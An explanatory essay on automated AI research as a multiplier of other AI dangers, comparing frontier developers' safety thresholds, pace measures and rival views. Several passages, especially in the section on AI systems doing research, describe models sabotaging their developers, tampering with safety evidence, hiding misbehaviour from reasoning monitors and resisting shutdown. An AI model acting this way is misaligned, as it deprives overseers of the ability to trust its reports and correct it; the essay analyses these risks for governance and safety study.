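# Automated AI Research as a Multiplier of Other AI Dangers

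## Danger thresholds, safety frameworks and automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work that AI researchers and engineers used to do, such as writing training code, running experiments and proposing changes to the next model's design. The companies that build the most capable models now track it as a danger, on the same lists as AI helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and acting without human control. It is an unusual entry on those lists because faster experiments don't harm anyone by themselves.

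Suppose a company builds a model that tells a would-be weapon-maker nothing that isn't in a textbook, so it looks safe to release on every biological test. The model is also an excellent machine-learning engineer, and with its help the company finishes the next model in nine months instead of the planned eighteen. That successor can coach a science graduate through making a pathogen. The first model has therefore brought the danger forward by nine months and halved the time available to prepare defences.

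Some people think that lost time is the main danger of automated AI research. Others think automated research poses a distinct danger of its own, and still others think a biological threshold already covers everything that matters in the case. The argument depends heavily on the words "threshold" and "sooner", which the companies' policies define fairly exactly.

### How a safety framework works

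A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the capability levels it considers dangerous, the tests it uses to look for them, and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition dating from between May 2025 and February 2026, lists twelve companies with such a policy.

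The research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, attached to each the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The trigger is a danger threshold, a level of capability at which, according to the developer, a model could enable severe harm without stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

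Since nobody can test a model by letting it build a weapon, companies rely on proxies such as expert assessments and simulated tasks, and they leave room for error. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each danger threshold, to flag that a model may reach the danger threshold before the next full assessment. The distance between the two thresholds is a safety margin. The test interval is the time, or the amount of progress, that a developer allows between full assessments. The margin needed depends on the test interval and the speed of progress, so Google DeepMind reserves the option to test more often, or to move its alerts, if the rate of progress makes the margin too thin. Once a model has reached a danger threshold, the safeguards are mostly filters and monitoring against misuse, plus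 protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

These conditional commitments have softened since 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise the second part on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stays closer to the earlier form. It requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" threshold, and during development as well for those at "Critical". OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise this framework, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that in November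 the company was still assessing new models against the same categories and levels.

### Biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both set one threshold for helping amateurs and a higher one for helping experts. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper threshold if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could take a new agent from design to dissemination without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic is concerned with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

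A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to equipment. Google DeepMind also includes radiological and nuclear weapons in the same domain. A model reaches its threshold if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to raise expected harm "at severe scale". Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also had a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

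The companies' cyber thresholds differ more. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It rates a model Critical if, without human intervention, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or can plan and execute novel attacks given only a high-level goal. Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level in September 2026, as *Path to Astra* explains. Google DeepMind again defines its threshold by outcome, as enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of such a model, arguing that defenders can automate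 too.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to define, because the danger depends both on what a model would do if it had bad goals and on what people have given it access to. Anthropic's threshold takes access into account. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company can therefore cross this threshold partly by giving an existing model more access. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model crosses it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

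OpenAI has no autonomy threshold with the same status. It places two related abilities under "Research Categories", which it studies but has not yet given High and Critical levels. One is carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to mount something like a cyberattack. The other is surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, to the point of causing severe harm.

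### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both developed their AI research thresholds alongside their autonomy thresholds or out of them. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint for further testing, and in the same revision added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development. OpenAI split up its "Model Autonomy" category in April 2025 and kept self-improvement as a fully tracked danger, citing a possible rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow from outside or inside. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has since merged its AI research and misalignment domains, as the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes.

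A company can define such a threshold by what its models can do or by how fast progress has become. Where the table below has entries in both columns, meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold.

| Company and level | What models can do | How fast progress has become |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Double the baseline rate, observed or expected, plausibly due in large part to automated research |
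| OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | | Substantially faster than historical rates, through the use of AI |
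| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | |

Anthropic nominally covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only AI research, partly because automating AI research alone could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly".

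Anthropic's pace condition is stricter than "double" suggests, because progress has to run at twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and also at twice the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three model generations. Automation, as opposed to more staff or more computers, has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Under the July 2026 revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dry up and the overall rate stays flat or falls. Anthropic wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each round speeds up the next, and it admits that this has been difficult to put into a working definition. In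 the earlier example of the company with the brilliant engineering model, the threshold would not be crossed if the successor arrived in eighteen months as planned, even if it would have taken thirty without the model's help.

OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist in its Critical threshold a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the event of interest, and the fivefold pace a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. Its example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, done in four weeks, so the same step took about twenty weeks in 2024. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that roughly three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator was met. Seven months at five times the normal pace would produce thirty-five months of ordinary progress. The post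 also correctly notes that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or specifies "several months", which leaves the company considerable room to decide when the period began. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is even less precise.

The evidence for these thresholds also differs from the evidence for the others. When Google DeepMind tests for biological or cyber risk, it has to assume that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't assume this for AI research, because hardly anyone will put more effort into the task than a frontier AI company does. It can therefore consider its own rate of progress as well as test results. OpenAI has already made a judgment of this kind, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

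### What "twice as fast" means

AI progress is usually measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of each unit of computation. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because this growth compounds, two such years bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore means roughly 81-fold growth in a single year, not 18-fold. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, then at *s* times the usual rate of progress it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *s*. OpenAI counts in model generations instead of effective compute, but on Anthropic's illustrative baseline its fivefold pace would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year.

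The progress speed-up, *s*, is how many times faster overall AI capability improves than at a stated baseline. People often confuse it with the researcher speed-up, which is how many times more effective AI makes a team's research labour. Anthropic warns against equating the two, because doubling an input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Extending its own example shows why. Suppose AI tools raise the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. Compute still grows only threefold, because it depends on chips, power and money. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 9 = 27 a year instead of 9. Since 27 is 9 to the power 1.5, the progress speed-up is 1.5. Even this overstates the tools' effect, because researchers who have ideas twice as fast must still wait for the same computers to test them. So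 when a company reports that its engineers have become three times as productive, we can't tell how much sooner its next model will arrive, though the speed-up is probably well under threefold.

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. To measure the resulting capabilities, developers use a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reports its own version, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that model's safety report. The statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, so that models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. School examinations are scored in a similar way when pupils sit different papers. A ten-point gain means little by itself, so developers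 watch whether scores are rising faster across successive models than they did before. A faster rise does not show which skills are improving, and an index can rise because of gains in coding and mathematics while skill in the biology laboratory barely improves.

A time horizon has a more tangible unit, skilled human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, which developed the measure, times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. OpenAI's forum critic would replace the fivefold pace with this measure, require a halt to development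 once the 50 per cent horizon passes two months, and have an independent body do the measuring.

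## The case that automated AI research matters most as a multiplier

AI developers list help with biological weapons as a danger because somebody could use it to kill people. On the multiplier view, automated AI research is on the same lists because it shortens the time until models cross the biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds, and until dangers that nobody has listed yet arrive. The best reason to rank it above any other danger on the lists is that it could bring all of them sooner, whereas a better hacking model brings only one sooner.

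Anthropic comes closest to making this case outright when it warns that AI research alone could make every other threat on its list "develop very quickly".

### What the multiplier multiplies

In this argument, automated research makes harms possible sooner without changing the harms themselves, so the word "multiplier" can mislead by suggesting that each harm gets bigger. In the earlier example, a company's engineering model cuts the wait for a successor from eighteen months to nine. The successor could coach a graduate through making the same pathogen in month nine as in month eighteen, and the pathogen would infect people in the same way. But defenders would have nine fewer months to prepare, for instance by testing misuse filters or stockpiling a treatment. An earlier outbreak may well kill more people, but only because they are less prepared for it.

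A model can therefore have this effect without being dangerous to use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Two statements Anthropic made in November are compatible for a similar reason. On 9 November it wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the AI research threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the first statement concerns a single model and the second the direction of the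 company's research. The multiplier argument, like the second statement, is about the company's pace.

Whether a danger arrives "sooner" also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold leaves out cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the trend may then well continue instead of accelerating. One could add that defenders who planned on the old pace have lost no time that they were counting on. But the threshold is still narrower than the worry behind it. If AI tools stopped a successor from slipping from eighteen months to thirty, the biological danger would arrive a year earlier than it otherwise would have, and anyone who took the multiplier argument literally would count that year as lost.

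The argument also assumes that the danger would have come anyway. If human researchers would have needed thirty years to reach a threshold that automated research reaches in three, or if governments would have regulated the field in the meantime, it is more natural to say that automated research caused the danger than that it hastened it. The distinction hardly matters if automated research brings the danger forward by months, but if it does so by decades, the multiplier view starts to merge with the view that automated research is a danger in itself.

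### The reasons developers give

When Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024, it gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. Models that significantly advance AI development could bring rapid and unpredictable progress, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". They might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Only the first reason depends on AI progress accelerating. The second depends on AI research being similar enough to other research that a model able to run machine-learning experiments might soon be able to run biological ones.

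In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day, Anthropic mentioned only the danger of being outpaced. It also ranked the two thresholds it named, using the numbered safeguard levels it had at the time. It wanted level 3 safeguards for a model that could help someone who has basic training make weapons, but potentially level 4 or higher security for a model that could do complex AI research on its own.

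Anthropic's reasoning has changed since then. In May 2025 it explained that the threats at its lower AI research threshold, the automation of entry-level research work, generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on anyone stealing the model. On the multiplier view, theft does matter, because a thief would gain the same research help as the company. The current policy has moved back towards the multiplier view. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry guard against theft by the strongest plausible attackers. Most of its other recommendations there are stricter versions of the safeguards against weapons misuse and sabotage that it sets out for its other thresholds. This is roughly what one would expect of a company that thinks AI research is dangerous because of what it leads to.

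The phrase about all the threats "listed above" covers less than it seems to. As GovAI noted, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The entries above AI research now cover only chemical and biological weapons, in two grades, and misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, while cyberattacks fall under the words "and more".

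Google DeepMind expresses a similar idea by calling research ability a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor", meaning one that can lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider social disruption. Its security recommendations reflect this idea, using a scale from the research institute RAND in which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. For biological and cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with some additions against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For one that can fully automate a research team, it recommends level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by states.

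Google DeepMind justifies level 3 security on the ground that a thief with unrestricted access could go on to build more powerful models and reach "other critical capabilities". It does not go higher because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's working methods, which would make the weights alone worth less to an outsider. Its argument for level 4 goes beyond multiplying other dangers. It writes that someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond all of Google DeepMind's other thresholds. That person would gain the listed dangerous capabilities earlier, and worse ones too.

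OpenAI warns that if AI research sped up a great deal, new abilities and new dangers could appear too quickly for its current oversight to spot them and deal with them. It treats the High level for self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require. The only specific safeguard it requires at High is security for the model, whereas a model rated High for biology also needs protections against misuse before release. This difference makes sense if research ability causes harm through later models and not through what customers do with the current one.

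But OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement in full, as a new and possibly irreversible risk in its own right. If self-improvement were only a multiplier, it would arguably belong in OpenAI's Research Categories, which include capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the company's safeguards against other dangers.

Outside the companies, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make the point more cautiously in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They write that automating AI research could hasten "the arrival of destructive capabilities", including those related to weapons of mass destruction. On this point they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The benefits of AI would also arrive sooner, and they consider it unclear whether the acceleration would be good or bad overall.

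### The argument in four premises

The companies give their reasons in a sentence or two each. Put together, those reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research makes the general capability of models improve faster.
3. Models that are more capable in general are also more capable in dangerous ways.
4. Safeguards do not speed up as much.

If this argument is right, models will cross the danger thresholds sooner, and with less protection in place, than they otherwise would. Checking models one at a time would then miss part of the problem, since a company's current model can pass every biological test while faster research brings forward the date of a dangerous one. Anthropic seems to have drawn this conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote in an October roadmap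 that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. OpenAI likewise named rapid progress in its internal research among its reasons for strengthening safeguards in August 2026. It also had more immediate reasons, including evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, so the announcement doesn't show how much it would have done because of the pace alone.

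### What follows if a premise fails

Chan and colleagues explain why AI should speed up research. A company with enough computers can run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, and use the improvements they find to build better automated researchers. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, although scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into working practices could reduce it.

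AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

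If AI did not speed up research, there would be no multiplier, and the only one of Anthropic's original reasons that would still apply is the hope that AI research gives early warning about other fields. But the argument requires only partial automation. A company whose researchers still make all the decisions but finish their experiments twice as fast may well reach the next model sooner.

Research could also speed up without faster progress if a shortage of computing power held back the next model. The dangerous models would then arrive at about the time they would have anyway, so lost preparation time would not be a worry. Control would still be a worry, because the company might have handed much of its research to AI systems and lost track of how its own models work. Chan and colleagues discuss that loss of understanding at length, and it could happen at any speed.

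The link between general and dangerous capability can hold for one danger and fail for another. Suppose a company's extra progress went mostly into coding. Its models would probably get better at finding software flaws, bringing them closer to the cyber thresholds, while their ability to coach someone through laboratory work might hardly change. Each danger would then have its own multiplier, and some might be close to one, meaning almost no acceleration. A health ministry that knew only the company's overall pace would have little idea when to expect trouble. Google DeepMind's warning about a thief who goes on to "other critical capabilities" depends on this link, but its framework offers no evidence for the link.

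Whether it is bad for dangers to arrive sooner depends on whether safeguards speed up too. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety work is harder to accelerate than capability work because its results are harder to measure. An automated researcher can see at once whether a model's benchmark score has gone up, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer without being safer. Human institutions may not speed up at all. Governments already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and time pressure could push them into rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

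For the argument to work, safeguards have to lag capabilities by enough to leave people worse off, and speeding up "not as much" doesn't guarantee that. In the running example, suppose defences against the pathogen would be ready in month 30. Without the engineering model, the company builds the dangerous successor in month 18, and people are exposed for twelve months. With it, the successor arrives in month 9, and if the defences still take until month 30, the exposure lasts twenty-one months. But if AI also helps the defenders finish in month 21, the exposure is back to twelve months, even though the defenders have gone only about 1.4 times as fast (30 ÷ 21) and the developers twice as fast. The comparison is somewhat generous to the defenders, because a company moving at double speed will also have built better models by the end of those twelve months.

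Acceleration could even help if safeguards kept up or ran ahead. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting systems that predict when and how attackers might strike. If these are easier to automate than weapons expertise, then by the time models can give a certain amount of help with a weapon, defenders will have better forecasts than they would have had at the slower pace. Software flaws are a harder case because the same model can find them for attackers or for the people who fix them. The outcome depends on whether defenders can use the model before it spreads.

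Chan and colleagues also note that deterrence might limit the damage even if attackers gained more than defenders. Some scholars think nuclear weapons have kept the peace because using them would be disastrous for everyone, and a similar balance might hold for other catastrophic capabilities. Other scholars dispute this even for nuclear weapons. The argument seems weaker still for the cases that most worry the developers. A threat of retaliation works best against a government with a country to lose, but the attacker described in the developers' biological thresholds may be a graduate whom nobody has identified.

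## The rival views: a danger in itself, or no separate danger

In the multiplier argument, the harm of automated research is that it leaves people fewer months to prepare for other AI dangers. Some developers and researchers think this leaves out the worst of the danger, because AI systems could do harm during the research, and people could lose control of the research however fast it goes. Others think the lost months matter much less than the argument implies, either because a company can test its models for each danger directly or because even a very capable AI would take decades to change the world outside the laboratory.

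### When AI systems do the research

Suppose the engineering model in the running example not only speeds up the work but also picks some of the successor's training data and drafts the report on the successor's biological tests. If it has goals its developers didn't intend, it could pass them on, or make the successor look safer than it is. It would have the same opportunities on an eighteen-month schedule as on a nine-month one.

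Anthropic covers this case in its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. For now, it expects the threshold to apply mainly to systems that major AI companies use extensively in-house. Such systems could manipulate how the company trains and deploys their successors, "as well as the evidence used to assess their safety".

Manipulated evidence complicates the multiplier argument. To say that a danger threshold is nine months closer, somebody has to know roughly where it was, and developers know that mostly from tests. If the AI systems that help run the tests are unreliable, so is the nine-month estimate. Anthropic expects that, by the time a developer reaches the AI research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. It recommends that developers then allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence.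 Anthropic describes this as a possibility, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

Even without sabotage, people could also lose the ability to check the research. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing code for errors.

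They give several reasons why automation could widen the gap. AI systems that do research may produce results that people find hard to follow, perhaps because the results rely on new mathematics. A company that needs fewer human researchers will also have fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. There will also be more to check. Reviewers who can read a hundred code changes a day will read only one in five if AI agents start producing five hundred. Each decision may also matter more, because the next model could be a much bigger improvement than the last.

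Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the gap could narrow. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for oversight, and AI systems leave far more detailed logs of their work than a human colleague would. Companies can also monitor AI agents continuously, which human staff would never accept. Similarly, few programmers read the machine instructions that their code is turned into, and their software still mostly behaves as intended. But researchers could just as easily spend the time saved on building more capable models, which would need more oversight.

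The most telling evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI, which monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, reported that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". One cause is that newer models can do much more without writing their reasoning down. Another is that their reasoning increasingly overlaps with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, but it tries to leave the reasoning itself alone so that models have no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, but he doubts that any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has already measured the decline in its monitoring, and it has no obvious interest in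 exaggerating it.

### Control and concentrated power

OpenAI also cites human control as a reason for tracking AI self-improvement. It fully tracks a capability only if the capability meets five criteria: it could plausibly lead to harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thinks self-improvement meets these criteria, and at the Critical level it warns of "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

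However, OpenAI's account of how control would fail begins with rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration, the concern that led it to track self-improvement separately. It sees loss of control as one result of that acceleration, so its view lies somewhere between the two camps.

Other writers think the loss of control is more basic. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that full automation would take us across a Rubicon into a future that is nearly impossible to forecast. If he is right, it makes little sense to say that automated research speeds up a timetable, because nobody could draw one up. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) warns that autonomous self-improvement without the right guidance built in is "fraught with danger for humankind", from misuse to misalignment, and recommends that people and AI systems improve each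 other instead. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported a similar warning from Anthropic's research institute, which also wanted the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing.

Another worry is that automated research could give one developer decisive power. Anthropic includes this risk in its definition of the AI research threshold, which covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

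Suppose that one company is six months of ordinary progress ahead of its nearest rival, and that automated research then doubles its pace while the rival's stays the same. A year later the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the rival one, so the lead has grown from six months to eighteen. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, the leader's effective compute has gone from three times its rival's to twenty-seven times. If both companies had doubled their pace, the lead would have stayed at six months of ordinary progress, but every danger would have arrived sooner. The multiplier argument covers the case where everyone speeds up together, but it mostly leaves out the case where one company speeds up alone.

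The power could also be concentrated inside the company. Pachocki worries about a world where a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to build and release something dangerous, with fewer colleagues in a position to object. Anthropic seems to take this seriously. It recommends that the whole industry, at the AI research threshold, have controls strong enough to stop malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive.

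### How much of this the multiplier view can absorb

A defender of the multiplier view can accept that all of these dangers are real but reply that they belong under other categories. Anthropic already has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the company's August risk report treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as three separate routes to catastrophe. Anthropic also expects that the sabotage threshold may one day apply to AI systems in government, which need not do any research. On the multiplier view, automated research would bring sabotage closer, just as it brings biological weapons closer.

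This reply is weaker than it seems. A model reaches Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly because people rely on it and give it access to sensitive assets, as a company does when it hands its research to a model. Automating the research therefore helps create the sabotage danger directly, whereas it brings a biological danger closer only through a later model. The reply is weaker still for OpenAI, which studies a model's ability to undermine its safeguards as a research category and has set no High or Critical level for it. The ability doesn't trigger anything by itself, but if a model that has it is also rated High for another danger, OpenAI requires its other safeguards to hold up anyway.

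The reply works better for the oversight gap. Much of the extra checking comes from speed, as agents produce more each day and reviewers fall behind. If a company slowed down, its reviewers could catch up. But people still wouldn't understand results that are beyond them or regain the skills they have lost.

A defender could make a similar argument about power, that an eighteen-month lead is dangerous mostly because of what the leader can do with it, such as reaching Critical cyber capabilities while everyone else's defences are built for weaker models. The danger would still be one that arrives before people are ready for it. But a company or government might use its lead to gain economic or political control without crossing any biological, cyber or autonomy threshold, and measuring the risk by the months lost before those thresholds would then understate it.

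### Testing each danger directly

Opponents of a separate threshold for AI research argue that models cause harm through what they can do. A model that can coach a graduate through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it took eighteen months to build or nine. On this view, companies should test every model for biological, cyber and autonomous abilities, and apply safeguards when one gets close to a threshold. Faster research only means that they must schedule tests more often. A threshold for research ability would add a vague category that the companies themselves have trouble defining.

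People more often imply this objection in how they classify dangers than argue for it at length. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. AI research has no tier of its own, although the company still tracks self-improvement under its other framework.

The scheduling part of the objection is reasonable. In October 2024 Anthropic switched from running comprehensive tests every three months to running them after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training. The compute threshold is reached sooner if progress speeds up. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to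 check that they were still valid.

The objection is strongest if a company will hold back any model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards are ready. The dangerous successor might then exist in month 9 instead of month 18, but nobody outside the company could use it until the safeguards were finished in month 30. Its early arrival would cost the company money but do the public very little harm.

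The direct-testing objection therefore depends on what happens after a test comes back positive, including whether companies would really stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to halting further development at a Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its competitors continue. Even a company that does stop can have its model stolen, and a rival may reach the same capability a few months later and release it.

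The multiplier camp can also reply that frequent testing is harder than it sounds. Anthropic dropped its three-month schedule because it forced staff to keep repeating tests instead of making them more thorough. Faster progress would put staff under the same pressure again.

Tests can also become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), models scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be useful when the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for its February risk report. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", was defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who chose it might have thought the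 chance was 1 per cent or 49. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science.

The problem has continued with newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. This counts against the idea that a company can simply test more often, but it applies to biological and cyber dangers only by analogy, because the tests covered research and engineering. METR has said that it lacks the expertise to judge those dangers.

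If nobody can measure research ability well, then a threshold such as "can replace all our researchers" is no easier to apply than a biological one. Thresholds based on the pace of progress are less affected, because a company can observe how fast its models are improving even when a particular test has stopped being informative. A company that schedules its biological tests by how much progress it has made has to measure that pace anyway, so it already has most of what it needs for an AI research threshold. The remaining disagreement is about whether a doubling of the pace should lead to anything besides more testing.

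### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the importance of speed for a different reason. They think AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI's effects to be enormous but slow.

Narayanan gave a recent version of the argument in a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, available as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In his account, models improve, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering. When factory owners first got electricity, they swapped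 their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that they could send electric power wherever it was needed and so lay out the factory around an assembly line.

If this is right, making better models faster does little to speed up their effects. Narayanan's example is a cure for cancer. The slow part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which can need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation in an AI laboratory removes them. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

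Narayanan also doubts that automating research speeds up AI progress very much. In September, replying to a chart of automation at Anthropic, he listed six things that people conflate: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway rise in AI ability. He argued that none of them guarantees the next.

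He has two reasons for doubting that automation brings faster progress. The first is that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but these companies release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether customers are better off. The second is what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have been producing more while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI may make this worse by steering users of the same models towards similar ideas. In July he also argued that AI lacked the creativity for research, but he set that argument aside in September because developers might soon overcome the limitation.

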